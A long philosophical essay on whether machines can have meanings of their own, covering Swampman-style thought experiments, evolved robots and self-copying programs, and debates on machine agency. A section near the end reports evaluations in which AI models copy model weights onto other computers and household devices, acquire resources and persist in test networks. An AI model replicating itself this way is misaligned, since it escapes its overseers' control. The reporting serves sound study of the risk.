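Counting only recent copies, so as to separate the wing from the foreleg, would also separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's eye, which are just as far apart in time but are the same type of thing. Nanay concludes that "recent" must mean "since selection last changed what the part was for", which brings function back into the explanation. He infers that a computer's intentionality derives from its programmer in a way that ours does not derive from natural selection.

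He concludes only that Dennett has not found a way to avoid studying how actual computers work. He doesn't claim that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

The charge of circularity can be answered, because a biologist can describe, without mentioning functions, what earlier forelimbs did that helped their owners leave offspring and when this changed. A theory can then define a forelimb's function by that history.

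If Nanay's objection succeeds anyway, the line it draws would separate designed things from evolved ones, and some machines would fall on each side. Exact copies of the first Moon robot are like mass-produced corkscrews, in that a plan settles what their parts are for. But if a detector arose from copying errors in a late descendant, no plan settles what it is for. Only selection could do that, and this raises the same difficulty as the eagle's wing, since some lines of detectors might have turned into signal lamps. A late descendant's functions would therefore be no more derived than a person's.

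### Swampman

Everything discussed so far has had a designer, ancestors or a period of learning. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with none of these. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson believed Swampman would have no thoughts. It could not recognise his friends, for example, because it had never met them.

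Many people find this hard to believe, and it is a standard objection to theories that tie meaning to history. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, accepts the result. Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing life history, but Millikan is concerned mainly with its missing evolutionary history. She first asks whether the dispute is only about words, like one that William James described. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him, and his friends argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has in one sense and hasn't in another, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

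Millikan argues that a science can generalise over a group only if its members are alike for some reason. Human beings are alike largely because their genes are copies from a common stock. Swampman is like Davidson because their molecules match, but it has no connection with humans in general, so the generalisations of human psychology do not cover it. Its organs also have no right or wrong way to work. If its brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking. She concludes that Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think.

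Millikan's argument shows that Swampman is not human. It is less convincing about whether he can think, because a science of how creatures use signals to get around might cover frogs, people and robots, which need not share an ancestry. Millikan still has to explain why that science would leave out Swampman.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, offers an explanation by comparing representation with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water would not be water if it were not made of H₂O, and imagining such a liquid does not refute chemistry. Similarly, Swampman could seem to represent things but lack the history of selection that scientists have found in all real representers.

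Peter Schulte objected that the two cases differ. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a creature's ancestry does not explain what it can do now, since Swampman has no ancestry and can do everything Davidson can. Papineau replies that what makes something a kind may explain why its members share a set of features, even if it does not explain the features of each member. Swallows, bats and dragonflies are all agile and have sharp senses because each evolved to catch insects in the air. Animals that represent their surroundings also share many features, such as the ability to recognise the same thing in different conditions and to adjust their responses by learning. Selection produced these features many times, rather than once in a common ancestor, because animals do better when they suit their behaviour to their circumstances. So Papineau takes this kind of selection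 to be the essence of representation, and concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". In 2001 he had left open whether creatures in a world with many Swampmen would have beliefs.

Papineau admits that his defence works only because Swampman is imaginary. But many real machines already recognise objects in varying conditions and adjust by learning. These features go together in machines because engineers wanted them, not because of natural selection. Papineau can count such machines as having representations by tracing their functions to the engineers' evolved brains, as Millikan's theory does with tools. If he excludes them, he has to explain why natural selection is essential to representation and engineering is not.

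### Real creatures without the right past

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, describes a creature that must have existed, which is another difficulty for the reply that Swampman is only fiction. The creature is the first animal with an inner state that, in its descendants, represents something. Suppose a mutation gives her a state that occurs when a certain predator is near and makes her hide. She survives and passes the state on to her young, who hide in the same way. On the selected effects theory, their state represents the predator because it has a history of success, but hers represents nothing.

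Gradual evolution does not remove the problem, because some animal must have been the first to take even a very small step from not representing to representing. Peters adds that this was true of every new type of representation, so there have been many such animals. The problem is worse for philosophers who think that consciousness consists in representing things in the right way. They may have to say that the first animal was unconscious and her young were conscious, though they behaved identically, which would make it hard to see what consciousness does.

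A defender of the theory can point to a similar question in biology. Sober is inclined to say that the cooling fins on the back of the first *Stegosaurus* to have them were not adaptations, though the same fins in later animals were, and few people find that troubling. But nobody explains what an animal does next by calling a trait an adaptation, whereas people explain behaviour by beliefs and perceptions all the time. If the mother's state explains her hiding as well as her young's state explains theirs, their different histories seem to add nothing to the explanation.

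Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a creature that existing laboratory methods could produce with extreme luck. A computer generates random digits and translates them into the four letters of DNA. A machine builds the DNA, and technicians put it into a cell. Nearly every attempt fails, but one happens to produce a human baby, "Randoman", who grows up and earns a doctorate. One day he goes into a shop to buy strawberries, finds that they are actually raspberries and buys peaches instead. Sebastián argues that either Randoman has representations without an evolutionary history, or we can fully explain what he does without saying that he represents anything, in which case we can explain our own shopping in the same way.

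Randoman has had years to learn, so he does not refute theories like Dretske's. Neander would reply that he has not really learned anything. Lalor (1998) reports in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that Neander thinks learning has to start from basic perceptual states whose content comes from evolution, so a creature without ancestors can acquire only "replica-beliefs". Lalor thinks content requires much less. If Swampman waves at a real fly, his eyes follow it, and the feedback helps to keep the relevant brain states active. These states now persist because of how they relate to the fly, so they have a very short history. Lalor compares this to riding a bicycle successfully at the first attempt. His proposal is attractive because it keeps the link between meaning and history without requiring a long history. But it leaves a smaller version of Fodor's question, which is how much feedback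 is enough.

### Two identical robots

Swampman tests whether a thing needs any history at all. A better way to test whether it needs ancestors is to compare two things, only one of which has them. Suppose two physically identical robots start up on the same lunar ridge. One has just left a factory. The other has a parent that has just assembled it, after a thousand generations of copying errors and selection that nobody directed. Each has a light detector that steers its wheels towards chargers.

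The engineers at the factory must have arrived at the other robot's design independently, because a copy might inherit that robot's functions. In a companion to the Randoman case, Sebastián imagines "Dollyman", grown from a laboratory copy of Davidson's DNA, and grants that this kind of copy inherits the functions of the original. The table shows each view's verdict on the two robots' signals on their first morning.

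| View | Factory robot | Descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Only makers and users give a machine's states meaning | Its signal means what the engineers intended | Its signal means nothing, or only what the first engineers intended |
| All meaning is derived, including ours | Derived from the engineers | Derived from natural selection |
| Meaning comes from functions, whether selected or passed on by a designer | "Charger ahead", because the engineers wanted it to find chargers | "Charger ahead", because its ancestors' detectors found them |
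| Original meaning comes only from individual learning | None yet | None yet |
| Feedback from a single act is enough | Begins with its first successful use of the detector | Already there, from its ancestors' successes |
| Meaning depends on present organisation or physical powers | Whatever its organisation and powers allow | The same as for the factory robot |

None of these views implies that the descendant thinks and the factory robot never will. Their disagreements are mainly about where the meaning comes from or when it starts.

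A small change in the story can make the signals differ in meaning too. Suppose the factory's engineers had never thought of chargers and had connected the detector to the wheels so that the robot would warm itself in sunlight. Both robots now drive to the same sunlit rock. On a theory of functions, the factory robot has succeeded and the descendant has made a mistake, although all their parts match. The case is like that of the coin detector, except that the difference in meaning comes from two histories rather than two countries.

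The difference need not last, because if the factory robot learns from the rocks and chargers it meets, its signals may acquire functions that its engineers never gave them. Copying itself might also create functions. Lalor points out that if Swampmen had children, selection could give the children's states content, since their parents survived because their own states matched the world. The factory robot's first offspring could inherit functions similarly, at least on the weak theory. The other 999 generations matter instead because they allow a lineage to arrive at a design that no person produced.

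### How far the intuitions reach

Many people feel strongly that two physically identical things must have the same thoughts. The story of a planet seeded by inorganic engineers draws on the same feeling, since a discovery about our remote past would not seem to change what we believe. But people also readily agree that the coin detector's state means something different in Panama, which could not happen if identical insides guaranteed identical meaning. Anyone who keeps both intuitions therefore needs a reason to treat minds differently from coin detectors. The reason cannot simply be that coin detectors are artefacts, because the argument is about whether being an artefact matters.

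Intuitions about Swampman were also formed in a world without Swampmen. Lalor observes that what walks and quacks like a duck is usually a duck, but only because nothing else happens to do both. Millikan argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that if the visible corner of a sheet of paper resembles the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest to resemble Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, a few minutes of sensible behaviour are a reason to expect more only if something designed the creature to behave sensibly. This is a good reason to consider a robot's history when predicting what it will do, but it does not show that the history is part of what its thoughts are.

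Dennett has little patience with questions about Swampman, although his own robot is about as fanciful. Millikan reports that he compares them to asking physicists whether something that attracted iron without a magnet's internal structure would be a magnet. Physicists, on his view, would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. The comparison applies to Swampman but not to the two robots, because engineers could build a machine that makes imperfect copies of itself without breaking any regularity in nature.

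The details of a case can also change people's verdicts for reasons unrelated to the theory being tested. Sebastián argues that if Randoman had no conscious experience, scientists could experiment on people like him without the usual moral objections, and he expects few readers to accept that. Randoman's childhood makes the idea especially repellent, but it is also the part of his history that a learning theorist would count in his favour.

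The opposite view, which ignores history altogether, also has a problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay posted on an online forum, imagines that drifting gas somewhere in the universe briefly forms the pattern "1+1=2". People who hold this view may have to say that the gas has stated a truth. A commenter replies that Swampman, unlike the gas, has parts that produce signals and parts that use them. That seems the right distinction, and both robots, like Swampman, have such parts.

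## Experiments and tests: what self-copying programs and machines have shown

Nobody has built the Moon robots, but since the 1950s people have made simpler things that copy themselves, and some of these have evolved. Researchers can use them to test claims that could only be assumed in a thought experiment, such as that selection among machines produces parts with functions no designer intended. In each case, it matters how much people supplied. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of the history that opens with *Self-Reproducing Machines*, explains that a machine can be simpler if it can leave more of the copying to its environment. A very simple replicator may therefore depend heavily on an environment that people built for it.

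### Von Neumann's automaton

Factories are usually more complicated than the goods they make. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make something as complicated as itself, or more so. He presented his answer in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, later published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His design has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine
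- a copier, B, which duplicates any description
- a controller, C, which makes A and B work in the right order
- a description of the other three parts, written Φ(A + B + C).

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* goes through the cycle. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the original description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from a stock of parts. Finally, the controller attaches the second description to the new machine:

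A + B + C + Φ(A + B + C) → two of the same

The new machine has everything it needs to repeat the cycle.

Von Neumann's design uses the machine's description of itself in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier reproduces it mark by mark. The description therefore never has to describe itself. Otherwise, a complete plan of the machine would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Cells do much the same when they translate genes into proteins and separately copy the DNA. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

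It also shows why reproduction needs no understanding. The copier duplicates the description, as Rocha puts it, "without access to its meaning", like a scribe copying a language he cannot read. The constructor acts on the description only by applying a fixed code that matches each instruction to an action, as Searle does with his rulebook. The machine never has to know what it is making, or that it is making anything. So reproduction is not sufficient for understanding, even when a machine does all the building itself. This doesn't rule out a self-reproducing machine that understands things, since people understand things even though their cells divide without understanding what they are doing.

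The design also allows for evolution. Suppose the machine has an extra part, D, for some other job, and an error changes the description of D so that it describes a slightly different part, D′. The parent still has D, but its offspring will have D′ and will pass it on. The offspring will not inherit physical damage to the parent's own D, such as a dent from a rock.

Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail. It occupies a grid of square cells, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours' states. Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, complains that Alan Turing's earlier theoretical computer was unphysical because its tape was separate from the head that read it. On von Neumann's grid, the machine and its tape are patterns in the same cells, so the machine can build both. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine would have needed about 200,000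 cells, far more than any computer of the time could handle. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described the first working version, with some simplifications. The machine needs no fuel and cannot repair itself, so it would fail Kant's test for an organism, as Paley's watch does. People also designed everything in it, including the rules by which its cells change.

### Programs with a human-written ancestor

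Nils Aall Barricelli was the first person to watch artificial replicators evolve on a computer, working night shifts on the machine at von Neumann's institute in Princeton in 1953. His program used a row of squares, each empty or containing a whole number. At each step, it copied a number *n* into the square *n* places away. When two numbers landed on the same square, the program put a different number there, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

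Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers that helped one another copy themselves appeared, and so did parasites. He had not designed any of these groups, but his rules did the copying. In later experiments, he made groups compete for a square by playing a simple board game, and he decided how to read a stretch of sixteen numbers as a strategy. Play improved in several runs. Barricelli did not choose which strategies survived, but the numbers meant moves only because he read them that way.

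In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the programs do their own copying. Ray wrote the simulated computer, its language and the first replicator, a program of 80 instructions that finds its own beginning and end, reserves free memory and copies itself there. He also designed the system to introduce occasional copying errors and remove old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the programs then diversified as they competed for memory and processing time, and how some became parasites.

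The best-known parasite had only 45 instructions and no copying routine. Tierra programs find their routines by searching the memory for a marker, a short pattern of instructions. When the parasite searched for a copying routine's marker, it found one in a neighbouring program and ran that program's routine. Because it was short, it copied itself quickly. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others captured the processing time of parasites that ran their copying routine and used it to copy themselves.

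The parasite's search has a selected function that Ray did not intend. He gave his ancestor program the search so that it could find its own routine, but the search persisted in parasites because it found other programs' routines. Mutants whose search failed would have left no copies, so this can count as a function even under the strong theory of function, which requires rivals that did worse.

The result of the parasite's search may also be a simple representation. The parasite acts on it by running the code at the location it found, and this succeeds if that code will copy the parasite. On Papineau's account, the result therefore represents that the code at that location will do so. If the code belongs to a host that captures parasites, the representation is false.

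Someone who thinks a frog's signal is about food has some reason to accept this. Others will think it makes representation too easy, since the program merely matches a pattern and always responds in the same way. More observations of Tierra would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree about every event in the computer.

In Avida, a later system along similar lines, programs that perform certain tasks get extra processing time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, used it to study how a complicated ability could evolve. They started with an ancestor that could copy itself but not do any logic. Its descendants, up to 3,600 at a time, could read two strings of 32 binary digits, and the researchers rewarded nine tasks that involved outputting certain combinations of the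 two. The simplest task doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU requires a program to output a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 where the researchers rewarded only EQU, so the programs evidently needed the simpler tasks as steps towards it. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first occurred. No engineer supplied the code that performs EQU, which is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's denial that machines can evolve.

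It is less clear that EQU is the program's own purpose. The researchers wanted it to evolve and rewarded it, so their intentions help explain why it spread. The program doesn't use the answer either; only the reward system reads it. But some instructions inside the program compute intermediate values that later instructions use. The researchers neither designed these steps nor selected for them directly, just as shepherds select for good herding without knowing about the signals in a dog's brain. If anything in Avida has a function of its own, it is more likely to be one of these steps than the rewarded output.

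### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first replicators by hand, so a critic can say that a person gave all the later programs their ability to reproduce. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without one in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their language. These instructions could move two pointers along the string, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a loop.

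In each round, the computer picked random pairs of programs, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes, ran it for a limited time and split it back into two programs. The instructions and the data were in the same string, so running a pair usually changed both programs. The researchers did not reward any result.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the pool of programs within about 16,000 rounds. When a self-copying program came first in a pair, it overwrote the second program with a copy of itself. The researchers traced one takeover back to a single string at about round 2,355.

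They also checked whether some soups had contained a replicator from the start. If so, it should have spread within 128 rounds, but by then replicators had taken over only 3 of 1,000 soups. Even a replicator that the researchers wrote and added took over only 22% of the time, since other programs often destroyed it. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, replicators still took over about half the soups.

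From this, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators came mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group at Google, cast doubt on that conclusion. They had developed a test that could detect a replicator before it spread, and they counted how many programs they had to check before they found one:

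| Source of the programs | Average number checked |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random strings, with all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with about half the bytes chosen from the instructions and the value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can put the two pointers at the same place in each half of the pair. If one program in 29 million is a replicator, only about one random soup in 220 would start with one, which fits the rarity of early takeovers in the 2024 experiment. But the last row shows that a well-chosen random process finds replicators much faster than interaction does. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because they need other programs to write over. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from combining pieces they had not previously copied together, replicators still appeared but could not take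 over.

So in this system, chance can produce the first replicator, and selection matters afterwards, as a selected effects theorist should expect. The first replicator's copying loop had copied nothing before, so it had no selected function, just as the inner state of the first animal to hide from a predator had none. The replicator's descendants exist because earlier loops copied them, which can give their own loops a function.

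Nobody wrote these replicators, but people designed the environment in which they arose. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the programs depend on a fixed interpreter, which determines what each instruction does. The choice of language also affects whether replicators arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single type of instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write had 60 bytes, and a variant in which it had 25. When they added one of these handwritten replicators to a soup, it often took over, but none arose by itself in billions of executions. By choosing a suitable language, the researchers made replicators likely without deciding what they would be like.

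That makes it hard to say whether the replicators are artefacts. The researchers hoped for self-copying programs and set up a process that might produce them, much like Juvshik's inventor who relies on chance. On that view, a plain replicator could be their artefact. But the researchers did not aim for the particular features that evolved later, which are the best candidates for functions that no human assigned.

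One of these features is tolerance of zeros, which the researchers had not asked for or rewarded. In the run they traced, the first replicators could not cope with bytes whose value was zero. Zeros built up in the soup, and then a new family of replicators took over. If the new family won because it could copy itself among zeros, the part of its code that made this possible has a selected function, even on the strong theory.

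Another candidate comes from a version with a different language and one long string of 65,536 bytes, in which the computer starts running code at random places. Many of the replicators that evolved had a short section that did the copying and, in front of it, a long section that did nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the idle code is there to protect the copying section. If the computer starts partway through the copying section, an error usually follows, and a long idle section makes that less likely, though it also means fewer copies. But they also found some very short replicators that were stable. A direct test would have to put replicators with and without idle code in competition.

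None of this gives the programs anything like a belief. The basic replicator in the soup copies itself over its neighbour whatever the neighbour contains. Unlike a beaver that slaps its tail to warn of danger, it uses no signal that varies with its surroundings, so it has nothing to be right or wrong about. Its copying code may have a function, but Tierra's parasites, which search before they act, come closer to representing something, although a person wrote the program they descend from.

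The experiment still matters to the standard argument from derived meaning because, if functions are the basis of meaning, an artificial system can acquire that basis without anyone assigning it. It is an open question whether more complex programs of this kind would evolve signals. In a version that used the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, several generations of replicators replaced one another, and some coexisted in what the researchers call a symbiotic ecosystem. This is more complex than copying alone, but it is not yet evidence of aboutness.

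### Physical replicators

Physical replicators need parts, and so far people have supplied nearly all of them. In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues built robots from cubes about 10 centimetres wide that could swivel and attach to one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes assembled another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. The researchers had made the cubes, programmed the movements and put new cubes where the robot would pick them up. The robot built its copy by stacking ready-made cubes that already contained motors and computers.

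In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman, Gershenfeld and colleagues described modular robots made of the same kind of blocks that they carry and assemble. Such a robot could build a structure, another robot or a larger robot, and the researchers used simulations to study how a swarm might decide which to build. These robots could take over assembly, but people would still have to manufacture the blocks, which involves mining, smelting and making circuits. This is the practical obstacle that Schulz and Hastings conceded.

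In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported self-copying assemblies, often called xenobots, made entirely from frog embryo cells. They let the cells form clumps of about 3,000, which grew tiny beating hairs and could swim. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clumps pushed the cells into piles. Piles that were large enough developed into new swimming clumps, and some of these could make piles in turn. The process usually stopped after one or two rounds. The researchers then used a computer search to look for a shape that would keep it going longer, and found a C. Clumps cut into this shape sustained the process for up to four rounds.

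The researchers had to take the cells from embryos and provide fresh loose cells for each round. The cells then did much of the remaining work without help from the parent clumps, because frog cells of this kind naturally stick together and grow hairs. The piles also became balls, so the offspring of a C-shaped parent did not inherit its shape. Selection therefore could not improve the shape over generations, and a computer had to do it instead.

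The cells have natural functions inherited from frogs. Beating hairs on a tadpole's skin help move fluid over it, and tadpoles with working hairs presumably did better. In the dish, the same hairs made a clump swim, which they did not do for the frog's ancestors. A few rounds of making piles did not give the hairs a new function on the strong theory, because no lineage of clumps outcompeted another by swimming.

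In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Martin Wyder, Lipson and colleagues studied growth rather than reproduction. Their robots consist of motorised bars that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Bars crawled together to form flat shapes, which then folded into a three-dimensional pyramid. One pyramid added a spare bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster going downhill. Robots could also take bars from other robots or replace failing bars.

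The title compares this with eating. But Kant's tree turns water and soil into its own kind of material, while these robots accept only finished bars, each with its own motors and battery. People made the bars and supplied the control. A robot that replaces its bars is closer to maintaining itself than a stack of cubes that builds another stack, but it is far from the imaginary robot that can make its own panels, chips and tools in a workshop.

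### AI models that copy AI models

A trained AI model is much easier to duplicate than a robot, because it consists mainly of a large file of numbers, its weights. People copy such files every day. Researchers have tested whether an AI system can, on its own, get a working copy of itself running. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported the first successes. The system based on a Meta model produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and the one based on an Alibaba model did so in 90%, on computers the researchers had prepared.

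The UK government's AI Security Institute broke the problem into 201 smaller tasks, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues describe in *RepliBench*. The tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying a model onto other computers, and remaining there. None of the leading models tested could do everything. They were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The Institute also cautioned that a model able to do every task might still fail to combine them.

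Later tests covered the whole process of self-copying. In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, reported that models could copy an AI system onto other computers in a test network with known weaknesses. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported tests at the AI company Anthropic on cheap household devices and simulated versions of them. The table gives the main outcomes.

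| Test | Model that did the copying | Model that it copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 6 to 19% of attempts succeeded |
| Palisade Research | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% succeeded |
| Palisade Research | GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% succeeded |
| Palisade Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% succeeded |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | A smaller model | Reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

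Palisade Research also found that a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not very alarmed. They pointed out that leading models are so large that moving one around a monitored network would attract attention, and that few computers could run one.

Anthropic's tests partly answer this objection, because they used small models and cheap hardware. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the company ran a model with 26 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a short paragraph would take several minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of such replicators might take days to double. It would be hard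 to shut down because it would have no central point.

The results do not yet show a machine reproducing in the wild. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) explains that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests that GLM-5.2 completed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to finish the sequence. According to Saxton, the researchers call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". If small models keep improving at the same rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's recommendation that people prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

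Three of the rows describe a model copying a different model. Nobody would say that a mule had reproduced if it operated a machine that cloned horses. GLM-5.2 showed impressive engineering skill by installing another model, but this does not show that it can make another GLM-5.2. The Qwen models did copy themselves, so they pass this test of self-replication.

Even so, copying a trained model is not the kind of reproduction that could give its states a new source of meaning. When AI researchers speak of "autonomous replication and adaptation", they use "adaptation" to mean that a model adjusts to obstacles, such as an unfamiliar device. In biology, the word means that a population changes over generations through selection. A model can adjust to obstacles while every copy of its weights stays the same.

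If the weights never change, the thousandth copy is like a watch from Paley's series, even if it reached its computer without human help. Its design comes entirely from the people and the training that produced the original. Whether the original model's states were about anything is a separate question, which we can't answer by counting its copies.

In Anthropic's tests, models passed on notes about problems they had met, and these notes could vary between generations. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that later models set up a copy up to 84% of the time with the notes, compared with 45% without them. Living things cannot use their genes to pass on what they learn, but *The Next Evolution* points out that engineers could let machines hand down what they had learned, as human societies do.

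Suppose copies with useful notes set up more new copies than those with poor notes, and this continued for many generations without human direction. Useful notes would become common, and a phrase that a model had written by mistake might spread because it happened to help. The phrase would then have a selected function that no person or model had intended. But so far the tests show only that notes help, not that rival sets of notes compete. Each model would also read its notes with abilities it got from training on human writing. For those abilities to evolve, copies would have to differ in their weights and pass those differences on.

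## Whether the maker remains the one who thinks, and what the maker may claim

People contributed to every replicator that researchers have tested. Some philosophers think this means a human is always the one ultimately doing a machine's thinking, and that a long line of copies only adds machinery between people and the result.

### The case for the maker

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out and then criticises the view that a machine's purpose and function come entirely from its design specification, which "tethers" it to its engineers' intentions. On this view, when a rover crosses Mars, the engineers are exploring Mars by means of it. The rover's agency is derived from theirs, just as a map's meaning is derived from the cartographer's. Surprising behaviour does not change this, because even when a programmer loses at chess to her own program, each of its moves serves the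 aim of winning, which she gave it.

Gräbe and Kleemann (2022), in *Intentionality and Machines*, extend the claim to automated systems, in which one component may produce information that another uses without any person being involved. They hold that any intention behind the exchange still follows from the intentions of the people who built the machine and the people who use it. This version is harder to refute than one about a single designer, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exchange. But if thousands of people built and use a machine, and they want different things from it, it is unclear whose thought its output is.

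### Baker's argument that computers can't act

Even if a machine's purposes come from its engineers, it might also have purposes of its own. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives a reason to think it could not:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, a being must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

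Baker treats the first premise as a definition. She adopts the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's idea that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". The thought doesn't have to be in words. Someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without telling herself so.

The second premise depends on the word "I". Baker imagines J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire whom kidnappers leave in Vermont with no memory. He finds work on a sheep farm and reads about the missing millionaire. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy and J. Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, no name or description can replace "I". Intentions need the "I" as well, because Johnson could think on the farm that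 J. Johnson ought to go home and still not go himself.

In defending the third premise, Baker admits that a computer can print the word "I", but she thinks this no more expresses a thought about oneself than the "me" on a poison bottle labelled "Don't drink me". One of her two main reasons is that programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought that one is that person. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer.

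The other reason is that people cannot be wrong about whom they mean by "I". Smith may mistake a heart attack for heartburn, but she cannot be mistaken about whose pain it is. Baker contrasts her with a computer, Q, that answers correctly when a question calls for its name but answers as if it were another computer, R, when a question calls for "I". For Q, "I" is just one more name, and Baker thinks the same is true of every computer. She concludes that computers cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent, and that "a computer can never have a will of its own".

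The Oedipus example shows that people can have the relevant facts and still miss a conclusion about themselves, but it leaves open whether the capacity to think "I" can arise from a process that follows rules. Baker herself says that nobody could infer their initial first-person belief, because the inference would need earlier first-person beliefs as premises. Children must therefore acquire the capacity in some other way, perhaps through brain processes that follow physical laws. A machine might also acquire it without inference.

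Q may simply be badly built. Suppose the engineers send the Moon robots a list of machines with low batteries. Robot 417 is on the list, but a fault has erased its record of its own number, so it carries on drilling. An hour later its own charge gauge drops and it drives to a charger. To explain what it did, we have to distinguish the information that robot 417 is low from the information that it is itself low. Baker says no description of a computer requires this distinction. A charge gauge falls far short of self-consciousness, but the example makes her linguistic test a poor way to separate all machines from people.

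Baker's argument also doesn't show that the designer is the one who thinks, since nothing in it concerns who made the machine. If it is sound, an evolved robot that runs on rules fails for the same reason as its designed ancestor, and there may be no thinker in either case.

### Berkich's reply

Berkich grants that nobody knows how to program self-consciousness, but he denies that intentions require it. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if their beliefs and attitudes make the action reasonable and cause it in the right way. His example is Thog the caveman, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before moving, he would probably be dead. He needs to represent himself as getting away, but he can do that without a concept of himself. Davidson denied that even animals have beliefs, so Berkich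 applies the account more widely than Davidson would have.

Baker later moved in a similar direction. In work that Berkich discusses, she distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that wants a bone digs where it remembers burying it. The dog has the rudimentary perspective, as infants do, because it reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. The robust perspective requires the ability to think of oneself as oneself, and Baker reserves it for persons. Berkich suggests that a robot might have the rudimentary kind and so be a minimal agent. He complains that Baker does not explain how children develop the robust perspective from the rudimentary one. Without such an explanation, it is hard to be sure that no machine could do the same.

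Berkich also disputes Baker's picture of programming. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that runs on notched plastic disks, with each pattern of notches sending the car along a different route. If every program were like a disk, the machine would contain only what a programmer had put there. But some machines gather information through sensors, as if the car had an echo-locator and cut its own notches when it met an obstacle. Others learn, as if the car recut the notches whenever it strayed from its goal. Programs can also evolve through mutation and selection, or write further programs, and he says that in these cases there is, strictly speaking, no programmer.

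Berkich's real-world example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control told them where to go, and they mapped the ground and chose their own routes. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

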